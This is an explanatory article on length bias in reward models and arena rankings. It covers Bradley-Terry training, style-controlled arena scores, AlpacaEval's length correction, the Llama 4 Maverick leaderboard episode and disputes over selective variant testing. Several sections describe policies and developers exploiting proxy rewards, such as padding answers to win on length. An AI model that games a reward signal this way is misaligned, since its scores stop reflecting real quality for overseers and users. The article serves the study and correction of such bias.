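# Calibrating reward models against human preference rankings to reduce length bias

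## Reward models, human preference arenas and length bias

A reward model assigns a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers train it to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use its scores to select or train a language model, called the policy model. Developers use these scores in place of human judgments because people could never read the hundreds of thousands of answers that a training run produces. Some surface properties tend to accompany good answers in the training data, and a reward model can end up rewarding the property instead of the answer's quality. The best documented of these properties is length. Since 2024, researchers have tried to correct the scores after the fact, some by adjusting them until they agree with rankings built from public votes, others by estimating the effect of length and subtracting it. Both corrections are called calibration.

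### Training on pairs

The training data consists of prompts with two answers each, one chosen and one rejected. Often a person made the choice, though upvotes on a forum or the verdict of another language model can serve as well. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra linear layer, which, as Huang, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), projects the model's last internal representation onto a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects these numbers to the choices. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one side wins:

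P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore change its weights the most.

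This loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes no probabilities, so comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). A score of 4 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore need not mean that the first answer is better. When measuring length bias, the pooled correlation of reward with length, taken over all answers to all prompts, mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. The within-prompt correlation avoids this problem because it compares different answers to the same prompt.

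The reward model's training loss has no term for quality. If annotators chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a model that scores by length alone predicts their choices better than chance, so training will reinforce scoring by length.

### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy model's weights. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would select the same answer. A larger N raises the chance that a good reward model will select a better answer, but if the reward model is biased, it also raises the chance of selecting an answer that exploits the bias.

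Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) changes the policy model's weights by training it on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a copy of the starting model as the reference. The reward model's scores are used only before this training, to decide which answer in each pair is labeled as chosen. Huang and colleagues, for example, sampled five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, scored them, and used the scores to label the pairs. Correcting the reward model therefore affects DPO only if it changes these labels.

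In reinforcement learning the scores act directly. The policy model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes highly scored answers more likely. Left alone, this would push the policy towards whatever strange text the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training maximises the average of

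r(prompt, answer) − β · KL(policy, starting model)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form: it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β at 0.5, half a point of extra reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals. So the size of the scores matters as well as their order, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can agree on the ranking of every pair and still produce different policies. A length bonus too small to flip a single comparison on a benchmark can still lengthen what the policy writes.

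### From arena votes to arena scores

An arena is a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The best known opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and receives two answers side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a 2026 paper on the site's voters, lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The designers chose comparisons over marks out of ten because it is difficult to hold so many different users to one grading standard, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues wrote in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

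Arena had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models in January 2024. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026). A new model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

The site first computed its ratings with the Elo system used in chess, which updates both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits people, whose form changes, but most language models on the site are fixed versions. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, which ignores the order of the games and fits all votes at once, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The same formula is used to train reward models, but the arena assigns one number to each policy model, whereas a reward model assigns one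 to each answer, which matters a great deal for calibration.

Arena shows some models more often than others, so the regression reweights the votes to correct for this. Since May 2026 it has also included votes from battles that start inside ordinary one-model chats. Arena found that these votes favour the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes extra terms in the regression that adjust for both.

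Finally the site rescales the fitted coefficients so that they look like chess ratings; Arena calls this step purely cosmetic. The name Elo has stuck to the result. On this scale, the expected win rate of model A with score R_A against model B with score R_B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Arena ratings use the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models, but with powers of ten instead of powers of e. A one-point difference in reward model score therefore corresponds to 400/ln 10, or about 174, arena points.

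For example, on the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 1,527 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 1,436, a gap of 91 points. That makes (R_B − R_A)/400 equal to −0.2275. Ten to that power is 0.592, and 1/1.592 is 0.628, so users should prefer Gemini's answer about 63% of the time, with ties split evenly. First and second place on the same leaderboard are only 7 points apart, so users should prefer the first-place model's answer 51% of the time.

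These percentages are averages across the prompts people submit to the site and the people who vote. A 63% win rate is compatible with DeepSeek's model winning easily on some kinds of prompt, and it doesn't show how good any particular answer is.

### What counts as length bias

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to give equally good answers different scores because of their length. It can favour long answers or short ones.

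The definition needs its condition about quality because a longer answer is sometimes better. Suppose a user asks how to reverse a list in Python and whether doing so changes the original list. One answer gives the command. Another gives the command and explains that it alters the list in place. The second is longer and better, so a reward model that scores it higher is correct. A third answer contains exactly what the second does, plus an opening paragraph on why lists are useful and a closing offer of further help. If the third outscores the second, the reward model is rewarding length. The error is worse when a long wrong answer outscores a short correct one.

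Over a whole dataset, both effects produce a positive correlation between length and reward, so the correlation alone cannot show how much of the reward is bias. Huang and colleagues write the observed score as the score the answer deserves plus a term that depends only on its length, but nobody observes the two parts separately.

One way around this is to fix each answer's correctness by construction. *RM-Bench* (2024) has about 1,330 prompts, each with correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown formatting. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the scoring, which compares every correct answer with every incorrect one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers comparisons where the correct answer has the plainer style, "normal" those where the styles match, and "easy" those where the correct answer has the more elaborate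 style. A reward model unaffected by style would score about equally well on all three. Of nearly 40 reward models in 2024, even the best struggled to beat chance on the hard comparisons. The markdown versions add formatting as well as length, so low hard accuracy is evidence of style bias in general and only partly of length bias.

### The evidence from 2023

Researchers had known for years that preference training made answers longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement came from longer answers. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human preference labels), Stack (technical questions with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made labels). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on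 WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

They then sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. If training had taught the policy to write better answers of a given length, rewards should have risen within bins about as much as they did overall. The gain within bins was only 2% of the overall gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure may be higher because answers there were already near the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

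The more striking experiment did away with the learned reward model. In its place went a formula that looks only at how close an answer comes to a target length L (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack, 120 for RLCD):

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The table gives the share of comparisons each method won against the starting model, so 50% means no improvement. The method in the last column involves no preference training. The starting model writes eight answers, and the longest is used in the comparison.

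| Dataset | PPO, learned reward | PPO, length-only reward | Longest of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training must have improved something besides length, because the longest-of-eight answers in the last column were longer than those of the policy trained on length (141 tokens against 118 on WebGPT, and 117 against 98 on RLCD) but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is the reason. Repetitive padding would take the policy far from the starting model, so the easiest way left to write more is to write more descriptively. When they removed the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and the paper acknowledges that they may favour long answers themselves. The result that holds up is narrower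 but still reflects badly on the reward models: on these tests, one trained on tens of thousands of preferences did no better than counting tokens.

The reward models' length bias came only partly from the preference labels. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the labels in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, which is a mild tilt. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often eliminated the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but left it at 0.62 on RLCD, and it lowered accuracy on all three datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Some of that loss may come from having less data, and some probably occurred because length carried real information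 about what people preferred. Any method that removes the effect of length risks discarding that information.

These were small models from 2023. Some recent reward models have the opposite bias and score long answers too low.

### The other benchmarks

RM-Bench and AlpacaEval are two of the four benchmarks that recur in work on calibration. AlpacaEval is the only one of the four that evaluates policy models. A language model judges responses to its 805 prompts, and its length-controlled win rate uses a regression to remove the estimated effect of length on the judge's verdicts.

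*RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on 2,985 cases, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and counts how often the model scores the chosen answer higher. The cases cover chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the successor to RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing yields 25% instead of the original's 50%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.

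### Two operations called calibration

In statistics, calibration usually means making stated probabilities accurate, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. In work on reward models, the word has two other meanings.

One approach is to match reward scores to a human ranking of models. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this with the arena scores of two policy models. The arena scores give an expected win rate through the formula above. The reward model then scores both models' answers to the same set of prompts, and these scores imply a second win rate. The method shifts the reward scores of the overrated model's answers until the two rates agree, without using length in the calculation.

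The other approach is to remove a measured feature from the scores, as Huang and colleagues do with length. It needs only a batch of scored answers and their lengths, not votes or information about which model wrote each answer. The method estimates the typical score at each length and subtracts it, which assumes that an answer's true quality is unrelated to its length across the batch. When longer answers are better, as with the fuller reply about Python lists, the subtraction also removes reward for their quality.

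Matching reward scores to human votes and subtracting the length trend can give quite different results on the same data. If a policy model wins 60% of human votes against a rival but the reward scores imply 80%, matching lowers the scores of all its answers, including short ones, by the same amount. This brings the implied rate down to 60% whatever caused the excess. The shift doesn't change how the model's own answers rank against each other, so any effect on length bias has to come from retraining the reward model on pairs relabelled using the shifted scores. Subtracting the length trend lowers the scores of long answers from both models and removes only the part of the excess caused by length; any part caused by bulleted lists or flattery may well remain. Matching doesn't require knowing the bias in advance, but it treats human votes as the standard, and arena voters themselves favour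 long answers.

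## Style control: separating length and formatting from quality in arena rankings

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model. That didn't match many users' experience. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post from the same month, attributed part of the discrepancy to voters rewarding length and formatting as well as substance. The post introduced style control, which estimates arena scores and the effect of style features in one regression, so that the scores exclude that effect.

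### The regression

Ordinary arena scores come from a logistic regression whose only inputs are the identities of the two models. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the left model's column, −1 in the right model's column and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the left model wins. The fitted coefficient for each model, β, is its strength in the Bradley-Terry model.

Style control adds four columns, for the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold elements. The probability that A beats B becomes

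P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), each z compares the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. LMSYS defines z as

z = normalise((feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B))

Dividing the difference between two answers' lengths by their sum expresses it as a fraction of their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20 tokens, as do answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but the fraction is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

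The regression fits the β's and γ's together, so length gets its own coefficient, just as each model does. Each model's β then estimates how it would do against an opponent that writes in the same style.

Style control doesn't automatically lower the score of a model that is both better and wordier than its rivals, because the model's β can capture its average quality. The length coefficient is estimated largely from variation between prompts, based on whether A wins more often than usual when its answer is unusually long compared with B's.

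### What length is worth in votes

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression includes both length and formatting, the length coefficient is eight times the next largest. Leaving out length more than triples the coefficient for lists, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Leaving out formatting barely changes the length coefficient.

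Converting 0.249 into a win rate requires an assumption, because the post doesn't define "normalise" or give any standard deviations. It says normalisation makes the coefficients comparable, which suggests the usual step of dividing by the standard deviation. If so, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good opponent's wins 56% of the time, an advantage worth 43 arena points. By comparison, 7 points separated first place from second in November 2026. An answer two standard deviations longer wins 62% of the time.

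An answer three times as long as an equally good rival has a fraction, as defined above, of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. If the fraction has a standard deviation of 0.3, that is 1.67 standard deviations. Multiplying by 0.249 gives 0.415, which corresponds to a win rate of 60%. The win rate would be 65% with a standard deviation of 0.2 and 58% with 0.4. If LMSYS applied the coefficient to the raw fraction, it would be only 53%. Because the fraction can never exceed 1, extra length alone can't raise an equally good answer's win rate above 70% when the standard deviation is 0.3.

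Users of another site also favoured longer answers. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare two answers. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These raw rates include any tendency of better models to write more. But users still preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers when Scale ran a regression that controlled for which model wrote each answer.

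### Which models rose and fell

Five models shared sixth place before the adjustment. The next table shows their ranks under each version of the adjustment. The last column shows their ranks on the arena's hard prompts before and after controlling for all four features.

| Model | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
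| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two "mini" models fell furthest, and GPT-4o-mini fell seven places on hard prompts, more than it fell overall. Claude 3 Opus rose the most, from 16th to 10th. According to the post's summary, Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but it stays in sixth place in the post's overall table.

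Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while controlling for formatting alone moved it up eight, so it probably lost more votes for plain formatting than for brevity. The formatting coefficients are small, but they measure the effect of a standard difference in style, and a model's change in rank also depends on how unusual its style is and how close its neighbours' scores are.

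Scale AI found a clearer split between the effects of length and formatting. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, while controlling for formatting alone left it first. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for formatting, since it often returned plain text that looked bare in the chat window. So length is the style feature that affects votes most overall, but for some models another feature matters more.

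### From an option to the default

LMSYS introduced style control as an alternative view of the leaderboard. An early 2025 copy on Hugging Face still lists the style-controlled rank in a second column. A preview of Grok-3 was first in the main ranking and third in the style-controlled one.

Style-controlled rankings seem to have become the norm by August 2025. That month Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. The announcement makes sense only if style control was the default elsewhere. The benchmark tracker LLM Reference lists the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view. The dataset of past leaderboards that Arena released in 2026 has both versions for text, vision, search and documents. Arena says in its *FAQ* that it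 uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because features such as style control are easy to add.

The 63% win rate calculated earlier for Gemini 4 Carbon against DeepSeek-V4-Flash used scores from the default leaderboard, which controls for style, so it is best read as the expected rate between answers matched for style. Gemini 4 Carbon's share of real votes could be higher or lower, depending on which of the two models writes more.

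In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone to the style features. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. In raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Once the regression also included length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and the emoji coefficient was slightly below zero. Grok-3 dropped after the adjustment and Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena planned to extend the tone terms to every category.

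LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients have also held fairly steady over time. It came with 140,000 conversations from 2025 and the token and formatting counts for each, so anyone can refit the style adjustment. The PyPI page for *Arena-Rank*, the arena's own ranking code, points to an example notebook that does this.

### The same correction for an AI judge

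Style control had a precedent in AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. The plain win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer. It was easy to manipulate by changing the length of answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9% when it was prompted to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible.

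Their remedy was to predict the judge's preference from three terms:

P(judge prefers m to b) = sigmoid(θ_m − θ_b + φ_m · tanh(length difference / SD) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x)

Here m is the evaluated model and b is the baseline. The θ terms represent each model's general quality. The middle term is the effect of length, where SD is the standard deviation of the length difference. Because tanh flattens out, an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. In the last term, d_x is the difficulty of prompt x, and the ψ terms allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

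After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recompute the probability for every prompt and average the probabilities. This average is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the judge would prefer the model's answer if both answers were the same length. Unlike the arena, AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model. It estimates the prompt difficulties once and reuses them, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change other models' scores.

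With the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same instructions. Models with short answers gained. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. Some sensitivity to length remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved the length-controlled win rate of a single 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length.

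The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to human voters, raising its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered only 38 models, and the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence for a gain is only suggestive.

Dubois and colleagues made this comparison in the spring of 2024, before style control existed, so the arena ranking they used still included voters' own preference for length. Removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts nevertheless improved agreement with those voters, probably because the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favoured long answers considerably more than people did.

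### When better answers are also longer

Both regressions are observational. Answer lengths were not randomly assigned, and models may write longer answers to exactly the prompts where there is more useful information to give. If so, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of quality, and subtracting it removes part of a model's score that reflects better answers.

LMSYS acknowledges that its style control analysis is observational. In its example, one model works through the steps of a reasoning question before answering. The working makes the answer longer and also more likely to be right, so the regression can't separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of correctness. The team hoped to run randomised trials on the effect of length and formatting, but the April 2025 post on tone reported none and repeated that the analysis was observational. The version of the original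 post now on Arena's site, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, keeps the caveat.

Dubois and colleagues attacked their own method and showed how badly this can go wrong. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lost and the long ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to brevity and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, compared with a plain win rate of 3.7%. They then added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's quality term first. This reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain one.

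No real developer would submit answers like these, but refusals have a similar pattern. A model that declines a request usually does so in a sentence or two and loses the vote. The regression would attribute part of that loss to length, although the voter was objecting to the refusal.

Scale AI's regression includes the time each answer took to load, and users preferred slower answers even after controlling for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that something outside the regression could be responsible. If slower answers were better in ways that Scale AI didn't measure, controlling for loading time would penalise quality, and controlling for length could do the same if longer answers were better in unmeasured ways.

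If only 0.1 of the 0.249 length coefficient is a preference for length itself and the rest is quality that happens to come with it, a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals' loses 43 points when it should lose 17. The coefficient can also be too small. If models pad their answers when they don't know what to say, voters' dislike of those empty answers will hide part of their preference for length.

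Two arguments support the method. The model terms absorb differences in average quality, so the problem is limited to quality that varies with length from prompt to prompt. Also, agreement with human voters rose after the AlpacaEval correction, when it should have fallen if the correction had removed mostly quality. But AlpacaEval uses an AI judge with a strong length bias, so the correction could remove a lot of bias before it started to remove quality. Human voters have a milder preference for length, so a larger part of their length coefficient could reflect real quality. The direction of the effect in arena votes seems secure to me.

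### Raw or adjusted scores as a target

How much length bias remains in a reward model after calibration depends on which arena scores are used. Suppose two policy models are equal in quality, but one typically writes answers one standard deviation longer. If all of the measured length effect is bias, raw arena scores put that model 43 points ahead, which is 0.249 on a reward model's scale. A reward model that gives it exactly that lead already matches the votes, so calibrating to raw scores would leave its length bias unchanged. Calibration would remove some of the excess only if the reward model favoured length more than voters do, as the AlpacaEval judge apparently did.

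Style-controlled scores remove the 43 points, but they compare the models as if their answers had the same style, while the reward model scores the answers as written. Calibrating the reward model to these scores therefore penalizes the wordier model for its length. If part of that model's advantage in votes came from fuller and more accurate answers, the calibrated reward model will underrate those answers.

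## Llama 4 Maverick and the reliability of arena rankings as a target

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". This experimental version was not the model that people could download. Its score put it second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

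### What happened with Maverick

The arena listed the entry as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, heise online pointed out that this label was accurate and that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. But readers weren't told that the result didn't apply to the freely available model.

On 8 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with prompts, answers and votes. The model's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Users found that the downloadable version lacked this expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

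LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena promised to tighten its policies and added the downloadable version to the arena, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to early implementations that still needed fixing. Neither reply addresses the main objection, that Meta advertised one model with another model's score.

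Style control lowered the experimental version's rank only from second to fifth. Arena's analysis of tone, which also controlled for emojis, lowered its rank as well. The downloadable version was 30 places below the experimental one. Ranks exaggerate this gap, because many neighbouring models had nearly the same score. Even so, the counts of tokens, headers, lists and bold text evidently didn't account for most of the difference. Voters may have liked something in the experimental version's manner that the regression didn't measure. It may also have been better at conversation.

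If a developer had calibrated a reward model to the score of 1417 but generated the answers with the downloadable Maverick, calibration would have raised the rewards of all those answers to match a second-place ranking. Style control couldn't have corrected this, because the voters had judged a different model's answers.

An arena score can mislead because voters prefer a certain style, because developers choose which model to enter and which result to publish, or because there are too few votes. Style control corrects only for the first problem, and only for the style features included in its regression.

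### Choosing which score to publish

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers could select favourable scores without breaking any rule. The paper discloses that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The team combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

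Public records leave out unreleased models, so the team collected 5,800 battles from the arena between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the arena's vision leaderboard. Models sometimes name the wrong developer, so these counts are approximate.

Each arena score contains some random error. A developer who tests N variants and publishes only the best score will tend to publish one inflated by luck, even if all the variants are equally good. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different candidate versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

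LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This was correct, since each interval extended about 20 points either way. But the argument about selection requires only noise and the freedom to discard the lower score, not a significant difference between the copies.

The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain from testing multiple variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the result of its simulation as roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

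A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for variants of equal quality. With n votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores are well known, the standard error of an arena score is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so selecting the highest-scoring of 50 such variants biases its score upward by about 14 points. Pooling the original votes with 3,000 fresh ones would halve that bias.

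Testing variants that differ in quality can produce a larger gain, but part of that gain is real because the testing has found a better model. LMArena considers this a benefit of the arena. That seems fair if the developer releases the winning variant, but the Maverick case shows that a developer may release a different model.

### Who could test in private

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few large developers. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

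The same reply promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear. Whether smaller developers knew they could do so is still disputed. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still describes the private testing as undisclosed.

### Unequal sampling

The arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small developer Reka. Over the whole period, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google's 19.2%.

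LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models because it excluded models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose developers don't publish everything else. LMArena's own count was 40.9%. The paper's figures of 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the count. LMArena also confirmed that it showed the best models more often, regardless of developer, to improve the experience for users, and the remaining disagreement is about whether that is fair.

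Unequal sampling doesn't by itself bias a Bradley-Terry score, but it leaves rarely shown models with larger errors. Retiring a model also causes problems because its score then reflects what users used to ask. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others.

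### Training on arena data

Developers whose models appear more often in the arena see more of the prompts its users write. To test how much training on arena data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of arena data in the training mix. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the arena.

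| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge didn't improve. Some of the advantage could come from familiar prompts, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

LMArena replied that a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge is not the arena, and that the experiment doesn't support a claim of a 112% gain on the arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with the arena's, but a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that a gain from training will carry over to the arena. The judge, GPT-4o, may also have favored a style that the model picked up from arena answers. The experiment is good evidence that training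 on arena data helps with arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show how many arena points a developer would gain.

### What the arena changed

In 2025, LMArena amended its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to explicitly allow all developers to test several variants and to introduce a public list of retired models from June of that year. In September 2025, LMArena began marking a model's score as preliminary if voters had first tested the model anonymously. The mark stays until the model has collected enough new votes after its release.

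Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses the mismatch in the Maverick case. A developer who wants a leaderboard score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 also let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can easily change the length of answers, but the current policy does not contain that provision.

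Singh and colleagues had asked the arena to go further by publishing the score of every variant it tested and limiting how many a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena still lets developers test several variants anonymously, withdraw them and receive the results in private. Selective entry therefore remains possible, although new votes should gradually remove the part of the gain that came from luck.

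### How few votes can change the ranking

Even with honest entries, the top of an arena ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Deleting two of the 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. In both of those votes, a leading version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

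MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Better questions and judges may explain this, but MT-bench also had only six models, so close contests at the top were less likely.

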